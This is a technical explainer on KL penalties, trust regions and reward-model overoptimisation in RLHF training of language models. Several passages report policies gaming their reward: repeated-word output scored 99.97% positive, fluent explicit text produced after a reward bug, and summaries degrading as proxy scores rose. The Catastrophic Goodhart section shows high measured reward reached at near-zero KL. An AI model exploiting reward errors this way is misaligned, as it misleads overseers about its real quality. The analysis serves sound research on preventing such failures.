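Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without the rejection rule. The two runs scored about the same on AIME problems after roughly 4,000 updates, but after about 5,900 the scores were 33.7% with the rule and 30.6% without it. The rule lowered average per-token divergence by only about 5%, so the benefit probably came from removing a few extreme episodes. In another experiment, a threshold of 0.003 nats rejected 0.13% of episodes.

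The rule accepts or rejects whole trajectories, but its limit is a per-token average, so the total divergence it allows grows with length. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a general default, which allows 205 nats over 4,096 tokens. The true total can be higher because their measure ignores changes among tokens the model did not sample. They also prove a bound on the surrogate's error that requires only the average divergence, not the divergence at the worst token. At 0.0001 nats per token and 4,096 tokens, that bound is about 2,500, so it offers no more assurance than the classical one.

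### Many small updates

All of these methods measure the divergence from a recent policy. After hundreds of updates, the trained policy may be far from the base policy even if each update was small. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence from the base policy can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive policies. Suppose the base policy chooses A half the time and B otherwise, the first update raises the probability of A to 57%, and the second raises it to 64%. Each update moves the policy about 0.01 nats per step from the previous one, but the final policy is 0.04 nats per step from the base policy, twice the sum.

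The gap is larger for rare actions. Suppose each update may add at most 0.01 nats, averaged over the new policy's actions, and an action starts with a probability of one in a million. The first update can raise that probability to 0.16% and the second to 1%. The divergence from the starting policy is then 0.08 nats, four times the sum of the two updates. After about twelve such updates, the action has a probability of one half. The caps sum to 0.12 nats, but the divergence from the starting policy is 6.2 nats. If the action starts out rare enough, even two updates can produce an arbitrarily large divergence. A cap on each update therefore does not by itself limit the divergence from the base policy.

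Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, so a weaker guarantee holds for a few updates. In the 4,096-token example, each update can change the expected reward by at most 0.45, so two updates can change it by at most 0.9. From the third update on, the bound exceeds 1.

*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts the KL of each update before applying it and shrinks the update if the prediction exceeds a budget. How fast the divergence accumulates over many updates depends on their directions. For small updates, KL grows with the square of the step size, so ten equal steps in one direction produce 100 times the KL of a single step. If each step has a KL of 0.0001 nats per token on its own, the ten together have about 0.01, which is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, while the ten separate divergences sum to only 1 nat. Steps in unrelated directions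 produce a total roughly equal to that sum, and steps that undo each other produce less.

Zhang and colleagues compared several KL budgets while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with two runs per setting. Late in training, the model's accuracy on a 500-problem test was 63.4% with a budget of 0.0015 nats per token per update, 71.0% with a budget of 0.00015, 71.5% with a budget that shrank during training, and 70.3% with no KL control. The 0.0015 budget was therefore worse than no control, and the other two were better by only about one percentage point.

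For a response of 858 tokens, the average length under the per-token budget of 0.00015, one update can add about 0.13 nats. Over 800 updates, about the length of the experiment, the budgets sum to about 100 nats, but the actual divergence from the base policy could be larger or smaller. A developer who wants to limit that divergence has to measure it directly.

A KL limit restrains the policy only on the prompts where it is measured. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence and tested whether a KL penalty on the current task's prompts kept the models from forgetting earlier tasks. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised average final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but it gave no consistent gain across three model sizes and slowed the learning of new tasks. Their own method, which holds back the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks,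 reached 67.3% and kept the measured divergence on earlier tasks lower than a standard training method did. Their bound on lost reward explains why the penalty was unreliable. The bound depends on the average KL over the old task's prompts and the old policy's outputs, which can be large even when the KL on new prompts is small.

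## The per-token KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Unlike trust-region methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) penalises divergence from a base policy that stays frozen throughout training. A reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer, scores each output. Training subtracts a KL penalty from that score for each token, so the penalty applies to the total divergence over the output.

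### Coefficients and totals, 2016 to 2022

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is rewarded for a task and penalized for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a small recurrent network that had learned to write melodies note by note. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and subtracts the total KL, which has the same optimum as a penalty of $c$ per nat. They set $c$ to 0.5 for melodies and to 2.85 for a second network that wrote molecules as strings of characters. The melody reward came from hand-written rules of music theory, and the best-performing version reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63.3% to 0.02%. They also halved the weight of both reward and KL with each later note, so a divergence ten notes ahead counted for about a thousandth as much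 as an immediate one, and in practice the penalty covered only the next few notes.

In an early example from molecule generation, the KL penalty did not stop the network from raising its reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms. Carbon is very common in the training data, so the base policy probably gave these chains a fairly high probability, which would have kept the penalty on them small. Jaques and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for them by hand.

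Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it to continue passages from novels with 24 tokens of positive or vividly descriptive text, aiming for a total KL of 10 nats for the positive style and 6 for the descriptive one. Human judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, the researchers used fixed coefficients of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

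They also trained a model without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The model produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Their base policy was a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They reported both the KL coefficient and the resulting total KL for several runs. The per-token figures for summaries in the table below are totals divided by the 48-token limit, so the true averages are slightly higher.

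| Policy | Coefficient | Output length | Total KL | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive continuations (2019) | adjusted during training | 24 tokens | 6 nats (target) | 0.25 |
| Positive continuations (2019) | adjusted during training | 24 tokens | 10 nats (target) | 0.42 |
| Summaries, earlier reward model (2020) | 0.10 | up to 48 tokens | 3.8 nats | 0.08 |
| Same, weaker penalty | 0.07 | up to 48 tokens | 9.4 nats | 0.20 |
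| Same, weakest penalty | 0.05 | up to 48 tokens | 19.0 nats | 0.40 |
| Summaries, final 1.3B model | 0.05 | up to 48 tokens | 18.0 nats | 0.38 |
| Summaries, final 6.7B model | 0.05 | up to 48 tokens | 14.0 nats | 0.29 |

A divergence of 0.38 nats per token is large, about the same as choosing one of two options 90% of the time instead of 50% at every token. The 57% policy from the earlier example diverges by only 0.0098 nats per step, but it would reach the same total of 18 nats after about 1,840 steps.

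Outputs then became longer and coefficients smaller. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a coefficient of 0.02 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens. At that length, a total of 18 nats would average 0.018 nats per token. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They noted that the total typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points of reward and may have been unnecessary.

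These coefficients are not directly comparable because each depends on the scale of its reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 under the base policy. The scores of Stiennon and colleagues are log-odds of human preference. At a coefficient of 0.05, a total KL divergence of 18 nats subtracts 0.9 points, so the penalized reward increases only if the reward model predicts that people would prefer the new summaries by at least 2.5 to 1. Jaques and colleagues subtracted 100 points for a single excessively repeated note.

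Transformers trained with PPO replaced the recurrent networks, and later algorithms have replaced PPO in many projects, but the KL penalty has remained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, builds the same penalty into a loss on pairs of outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularisation, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The main exception is training for long mathematical reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), for example, omits the penalty.

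The base policy has also changed. Lambert notes that it is usually an instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. In that case, a small total KL is a poor measure of the distance from the original pretrained model, as with repeated trust-region updates.

### Subtracting the log-ratio at each token

To apply the penalty, the trained policy writes an output, and the frozen base policy then computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens. At each token, training subtracts the coefficient times the log-ratio of the two probabilities. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, as *Safe RLHF* (2023) sets out. With $r(y)$ for that score, the reward at token $t$ is

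$$R_t = -\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the trained policy gives the three tokens of a short output probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the base policy gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 1.10, which sum to 1.79 nats. If the coefficient is 0.05 and the reward model's score is 1, the per-token rewards are −0.035, 0 and 0.945, which sum to 0.91.

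The 1.79 nats is the log-ratio for this one output, and the total KL is the average over many outputs. A single output can have a negative log-ratio if it contains tokens that training has made less likely, although the average over all outputs is never negative. Lambert's example code also computes an alternative that sums over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. This removes the noise from sampling the next token, but the result still depends on which prefixes the policy sampled.

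Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. used no discounting, so PPO credits each token with all later rewards and penalties. This matters when an early token leads to a part of the output where the two policies disagree. In the earlier example of routes A and B, the first token on route B adds 2.2 nats to that output's log-ratio, and the next 200 tokens add another 10 on average. Without discounting, the expected return for the first token includes the penalty for all 12.2 nats. With the discounting in *Sequence Tutor*, it would include almost none of the penalty for tokens beyond the first ten.

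### Adjusting the coefficient to reach a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different totals, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target total and let a controller adjust the coefficient. The controller computes the relative error

$$e = \frac{\text{measured KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},$$

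limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies the coefficient by $1 + 0.1e$. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, and the coefficient rises by 2%. When the total is far above the target, the coefficient doubles in about 35 adjustments. When the total is far below, it falls by 2% each time, so the penalty weakens until the policy moves away from the base.

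A fixed coefficient sets how much extra reward is needed to justify each additional nat of KL, so the total KL depends on how much reward is available. A KL target sets the total instead, and a controller adjusts the coefficient to reach it. If every score from the reward model doubles, the effect under a fixed coefficient is the same as halving the coefficient, and the policy moves further from the base. With a target, the controller doubles the coefficient and the policy ends up where it was before.

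If the reward model offers little real improvement, a policy trained with a fixed coefficient stays near the base. A controller with a KL target instead keeps lowering the coefficient until the total KL reaches 10 nats, even if the policy can get there only by exploiting small errors in the reward model. The KL can also exceed the target, because the controller reacts only after the policy has overshot. The controller measures an average over a batch of prompts, so an average of 10 nats can combine 2 nats on most prompts with 50 on a few.

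A fixed target for total KL divergence allows less per token on longer outputs. A target of 10 nats allows about 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens, but 0.01 over 1,000. Keeping the per-token figure at 0.42 over 1,000 tokens would allow a total of 420 nats.

Both approaches have remained in use. Stiennon and colleagues went back to a fixed coefficient for their main runs, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes adjusting the coefficient to reach a target KL divergence as common practice.

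### The policy that a fixed coefficient favours

For a fixed coefficient, it is possible to write down the best policy exactly. Lambert gives the full derivation, and the main steps are short. Define a new distribution by multiplying the base policy's probability of each whole output by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

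Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take the divergence of any policy $\pi$ from this distribution and expand the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\beta} + \ln Z.$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

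The left-hand side is the training objective. On the right, $\beta \ln Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the last term is never negative. The objective is therefore largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley proposed in 2022 that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference (Korbak's 2024 thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists the paper among its contributions). The base policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as evidence about which outputs are good, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always write the highest-scoring output.

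Under this formula, two whole outputs with the same score keep the relative probabilities they had under the base policy. If one scores higher by $\Delta$, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.35, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 17. With 0.05, it multiplies them by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A coefficient that looks small next to the reward can therefore let the reward reverse very large odds under the base policy.

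The length of the output does not appear anywhere. The log-ratio of an output under the optimal and base policies is $r(y)/\beta - \ln Z$, whether it has 24 tokens or 10,000. For individual tokens, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})},$$

where $V$ of a prefix is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the ways in which the base policy would finish it. A token becomes more likely only if it improves the prospects of the finished output. If a token makes no difference to the expected result, its probability doesn't change.

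The penalty is very effective against gibberish, because gibberish is extremely improbable under the base policy. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the base policy gave each token of a 24-token string the probability of a random guess, a policy that always produced that string would diverge from it by about 260 nats. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty would be 13 points. Fluent text with bad content incurs a much smaller penalty. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident, when a bug caused training to reward negative sentiment while still keeping the text close to natural language. They had told the human labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to answer every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text.

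Training does not necessarily reach the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from a small base model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the best possible at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences because it would take too many samples. Finding outputs typical of a policy 10 nats from the base model takes very roughly $e^{10}$ samples, or 22,000, and at 18 nats it takes about 66 million.

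### How much reward a total buys

Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's score rose approximately in proportion to the square root of the total KL during training. They explained that, close to the base policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change in the policy, while the KL grows in proportion to the square of that change.

The reweighted optimum gives the same relationship for larger changes if the scores follow a normal distribution under the base policy. Multiplying a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. The total KL is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so

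$$\text{reward gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2 \times \text{total KL}}.$$

No policy can gain more at the same total KL divergence. At 2 nats the gain is 2 standard deviations, at 8 nats it is 4, and at 18 nats it is 6. Doubling the gain requires four times as many nats. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their straight line might be an upper bound on reward, and for normally distributed scores that guess is correct.

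The formula also predicts that halving the coefficient quadruples the total. The three runs by Stiennon and colleagues with the same reward model come fairly close to this. Starting from 3.8 nats at a coefficient of 0.10, the formula predicts 7.8 nats at 0.07 and 15.2 at 0.05, and the measured totals were 9.4 and 19.0.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to use a KL budget. It draws $n$ outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its total KL is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which doesn't depend on the reward or on the length of the outputs. This is 1.2 nats for $n = 8$ and 5.2 nats for $n = 512$. With normally distributed scores, best-of-512 raises the score by about 3.0 standard deviations, close to the limit of 3.2 for any policy with the same total KL.

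Best-of-$n$ would need about 3 million samples to reach the same KL divergence as the final 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model of Stiennon and colleagues (14 nats), and about 180 million to match their smaller model (18 nats). Spread over 48 tokens, either divergence is under half a nat per token, but it allows as much selection as picking the best of millions of attempts.

Reinforcement learning usually reaches a lower reward than the best possible for a given KL. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares standard RLHF with a version that spreads the reward model's score over the tokens responsible for it. The second version got a higher reward at almost every level of KL. Standard training also moved too far from the base policy and then came part of the way back. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports final rewards for a range of KL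 penalty coefficients. The reward did not rise steadily with the KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training. The total KL therefore measures how far a policy has moved and determines the best reward it could have reached, but the reward it actually reached has to be measured separately.

### Where true quality starts to fall

The scores so far come from the reward model, which only approximates what people want. To test this approximation, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation made people like the summaries more. As optimisation increased further, their preference fell while the reward model's prediction kept rising, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

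The most extreme policy they show had a total KL of 250 nats, or about 5 nats per token. Its summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, but they were long, ungrammatical and nearly identical in style. Most used the same misspelled words and ended by begging for help, even though the posts were about unrelated topics, such as a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the same effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and measured the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 60,000, which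 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the base. With $d$ for the square root of the total KL, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the proxy, these formulas fitted the results:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \ d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\ \ d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Because KL is the square of $d$, the gain is gone once the total KL reaches four times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data moved the peak to a higher KL. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

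Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same amount of optimisation, so a developer can't use a KL total that was safe for one method as the limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much like ending training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. It also relies on a gold model that resembles the proxies, and human preferences may differ from a reward model in other ways. But the result agrees with the mathematics in one respect, since the penalty does not depend on which high-scoring outputs are really good.

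The best coefficient therefore depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller one, overall performance dropped sharply as the coefficient shrank. With the larger one, a weaker penalty improved performance. On AlpacaEval, the lowest coefficient gave the highest score. GPT-4 is the judge in that test, and the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against those models raised the score even when other skills got worse.

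The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks fell during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times their default, but this reduced the reward considerably and still did not eliminate the drops. Mixing in training on pretraining text worked better.

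### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, identifies a more serious failure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The paper proves that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while their true reward is no higher than the base policy's.

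"Heavy-tailed" here means that very large errors, though rare, are not rare enough. Formally, the average of $e^{sX}$ for an error $X$ is infinite for every positive $s$, however small. The derivation of the optimal policy shows why this matters. Since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is never negative, every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \beta\ln Z.$$

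If the reward errors are light-tailed, $Z$ is finite for a large enough penalty coefficient, and a small total KL divergence limits the reward the policy can reach. If they are heavy-tailed, $Z$ is infinite for every coefficient, so a small total KL divergence no longer limits the reward, and no optimal policy exists.

For example, suppose that under the base policy the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, for any $t$ of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5, and the probability of a score above a million is $10^{-18}$. A policy that writes an output scoring above a million once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has a total KL of $\mathrm{kl}(0.001, 10^{-18})$, or 0.034 nats, and an average score of about 1,500.

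Going further into the tail makes the divergence smaller and the reward larger. A policy that scores above $10^{10}$ on one in 100,000 outputs has a total KL of 0.0006 nats and an average score of 150,000. No fixed coefficient can prevent this, because the reward grows without limit while the penalty shrinks. If the probability of a score exceeding $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, a total KL of 0.034 nats could raise the average from 1 to at most 1.28.

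The first policy's outputs match the base policy's 99.9% of the time, so if the huge scores are errors, its real quality hardly changes. Its divergence averages 0.0007 nats per token over 48 tokens, far below any of the totals in the table above. A developer would find the reward suspicious but not the KL.

Kwa and colleagues define the divergence as an average over the states in an episode rather than a sum. This makes little difference to the theorem, because for outputs of a fixed length the sum is the average times the length, and both can be made arbitrarily small.

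They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true quality. Independence is a strong condition. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the outputs that the reward model most overrated were also bad summaries, and people liked the summaries less as the penalty weakened. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without heavy tails, but heavy tails make it possible at almost zero KL divergence.

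To find out whether real reward models have this problem, Kwa and colleagues adapted a method that searches for token sequences with extreme scores. They used it to measure the tails of existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. The theorem also can't apply literally to a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length, because such a model can write only finitely many outputs, so the reward has a maximum and $Z$ is finite. A pass-or-fail reward can never be heavy-tailed, and the earlier bound, the reward gain divided by the coefficient, holds for it. Kwa and colleagues are concerned about future rewards with no natural ceiling, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in practice.

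Other researchers have proposed replacing KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare outputs. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), and Audrey Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), both argue for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

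$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\times \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(r)}.$$

A cap on the chi-squared divergence therefore limits the reward gain whenever the score has a finite variance under the base policy, even if its tail is heavy. In the example, the policy that writes an output worth a million points one time in a thousand has a KL of 0.034 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about $10^{12}$. Capping the chi-squared divergence at 1 would rule out that policy and, because the score's variance is 0.75, limit any gain to 0.87 points.

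The chi-squared divergence does not add up over steps, which is a drawback for long sequences. When the steps are independent, 1 plus the total divergence is the product of 1 plus the divergence at each step, so the total grows exponentially. For the 57% policy, the divergence is 0.0196 at a single step, passes 1 after 36 steps, and reaches about 270 million after 1,000, when the total KL is 9.8 nats.

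## Token-level and sequence-level penalties: gradients, DPO and output length

A KL penalty on whole outputs keeps the total KL at or below the reward gain divided by the penalty coefficient, however long the outputs are. This bound assumes that training maximises the penalised reward, but many current programs follow only part of that reward's gradient. The part they leave out matters more as outputs get longer.

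### How one token changes which prefixes come later

In RLHF with PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so the return for an early token includes the penalties on all later ones. Many newer programs instead compute the KL at each position of a sampled output, add up these values and differentiate the sum. This token-level loss treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, so its gradient leaves out how changing the policy at one token changes which prefixes come up later.

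An output of two tokens is enough to show the difference. The first token is A or B, and the trained policy chooses B with probability $p$, the base policy with probability $b$. After A, the two policies agree on the second token. After B, they diverge by $k$ nats. By the chain rule the total KL is $\mathrm{kl}(p,b) + pk$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is

$$\ln\frac{p\,(1-b)}{(1-p)\,b} + k.$$

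The logarithm is the derivative of the first token's own divergence with respect to $p$. The $k$ is there because a policy that chooses B more often also more often reaches the prefix where the two policies disagree. The token-level loss includes $k$ whenever a sample contains B, but it treats the frequency of B as fixed, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is the logarithm alone. If both policies choose B half the time, the logarithm is zero and the loss has no gradient on the first token, even if $k$ is 50 nats. The loss still pulls the second token towards the base policy.

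Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the general form. With $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities at token $t$, and $\nabla$ for the gradient, the two versions are

$$\text{full:}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\rho_s\Big)\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big], \qquad \text{token-level:}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\rho_t\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

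The full gradient weights each token by all the log-ratios from that token to the end of the output, while the token-level gradient uses only that token's log-ratio. Earlier log-ratios drop out of both because a token cannot affect what came before it. Entesari and colleagues prove that the same split into a current-token part and a later-token part is exact, and their regulariser leaves out the later-token part.

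### Why the bound on the total fails

Leaving out the divergence at later tokens changes the policy that training converges to. Under the full gradient, a token gains probability according to the expected reward after it, minus the penalty for later divergence. The token-level loss doesn't subtract this penalty, so each token's final probability is its base probability multiplied by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $Q$ is the expected reward after that token is chosen.

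Suppose the base policy picks the right token with probability 0.5 at every position, and an output earns a reward of 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. With a coefficient of 0.1, the bound on the total KL is 10 nats. The table shows the policies that the two gradients converge to.

| Length | Base success rate | Full gradient: success rate and total KL | Token-level loss: success rate and total KL |
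|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1% | 96%, 6.4 nats | 99.95%, 6.9 nats |
| 20 tokens | one in a million | 2%, 0.18 nats | 99.9%, 13.8 nats |
| 100 tokens | one in $10^{30}$ | almost 0%, almost 0 nats | 99.5%, 69 nats |

The token-level loss weighs expected reward against the KL at each token separately, not against the KL summed over the sequence. Here it allows 0.69 nats per token, so the total can pass the 10-nat bound by 20 tokens and reach about seven times the bound by 100. In general, the loss limits each step's KL to the largest possible reward gain divided by the coefficient. It therefore acts more like a per-step cap than a penalty on the total, and the ceiling on the total grows in proportion to length.

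Real training may never reach these end points. A policy that succeeds once in a million attempts would hardly ever sample a success to learn from.

### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos compared the gradients by distillation, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to minimise its KL from a 70-billion-parameter one on 7,500 mathematics prompts, with no reward. The two models start far apart, so the total KL is large. A correct token-level loss reduced it, the full gradient reduced it faster, and two less noisy estimates of the full gradient were faster still.

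Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the token-level loss anyway for reasoning models and agents. They argue that with long outputs the full gradient penalises each token for everything written after it, and that this restraint does not help when the reward is reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven test sets. WARP, an earlier method that penalises the total divergence, reached 10.6%. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a descendant of PPO, scores each output against others for the same prompt and uses a token-level penalty. It reached 31.2%, and 34.8% with a moving base policy.

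WARP and GRPO differ in more than their KL gradients, so the whole 20-point gap can't be attributed to the penalty. The two papers also measured different things. The only goal of distillation is a small KL, and the full gradient does better there. The goal of the search task is reward, and a looser KL constraint may well earn more of it. The accuracy scores don't show how far each policy moved from the base policy.

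The base policy is an exponential moving average of the trained policy's parameters, updated every ten steps with a weight of 0.99 on the old value, so it trails the trained policy by roughly a thousand steps. As with trust-region updates, the trained policy can stay close to this moving base and still end up far from the original model.

### Forward and reverse KL

In this literature, the usual KL(trained ‖ base) is called reverse KL. Forward KL is KL(base ‖ trained), which averages over what the base policy does. Some programs use forward KL even though their developers didn't choose it.

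*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes summing token-level estimates as the common way to estimate the total KL. The simplest estimate for a token is its log-ratio. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating this estimate while holding the sampled token fixed gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. A popular refinement adds the base probability divided by the trained probability, minus 1, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Differentiating the refined version in the same way gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL, which comes entirely from the added term. Tang and Munos found this pattern in the published pseudocode for GRPO and suspect that it affects several open-source libraries.

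Forward and reverse KL nearly agree when the divergence is small, so mixing them up hardly matters then. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the forward and reverse versions reached about the same reward at the same total KL. But in the distillation experiment, the version that computes forward KL made little progress in reducing the reverse KL.

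For rare events the two penalties permit very different behaviour. The best policy under a forward penalty on whole outputs gives output $y$ the probability

$$\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take an event that happens once in a million outputs under the base policy and earns a reward of 1, with a coefficient of 0.1. The reverse penalty lets its probability rise to about 2%. The forward penalty lets it rise to about 90%, and it would do the same for an event with a probability of one in a trillion. Forward KL mostly charges for abandoning what the base policy usually does, and hardly at all for taking up something it almost never does. A developer who uses the penalty to keep rare, dangerous outputs rare therefore has strong reason to check which one the code computes.

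Forward KL can give better task performance than reverse KL. Zhang and Ba computed the KL over the 32 most probable tokens at each position, plus a sampled estimate for the rest. On the search tests, average accuracy was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Forward KL also kept the policy's choices more varied for most of training. When they added a term that spreads probability beyond the most likely tokens, reverse KL caught up, reaching 42.5%.

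### Dividing by output length

Training code usually averages its loss over tokens, and the effect depends on which terms it divides by the output's length. If it divides both the reward term and the KL penalty, they shrink by the same factor, so a nat of KL offsets as much reward in an output of 10,000 tokens as in one of 100. Only the weight of each output relative to others changes.

If the code divides only the penalty by output length, the penalty applies to the per-token average, so each nat is penalized less in longer outputs. The policy can then also lower its penalty by writing more. For example, a 100-token output with a log-ratio of 10 nats averages 0.1 nats per token. Adding 100 tokens on which the two policies agree lowers the average to 0.05 nats, although the output is no closer to what the base policy would write.

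Current libraries mostly divide both the reward term and the KL penalty by a token count. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the original GRPO loss sums the two together over tokens, then divides by the output's length. The code of a GRPO trainer hosted on Hugging Face does the same. TRL also offers the normalisation from *DAPO*, which divides by the number of tokens in the batch because dividing by each output's length corrects long, bad answers too little. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*, one setting averages the penalty over all tokens in the batch, and the other averages in two stages. With either setting, a nat of KL keeps the same weight relative to reward, as long as the reward term is averaged the same way.

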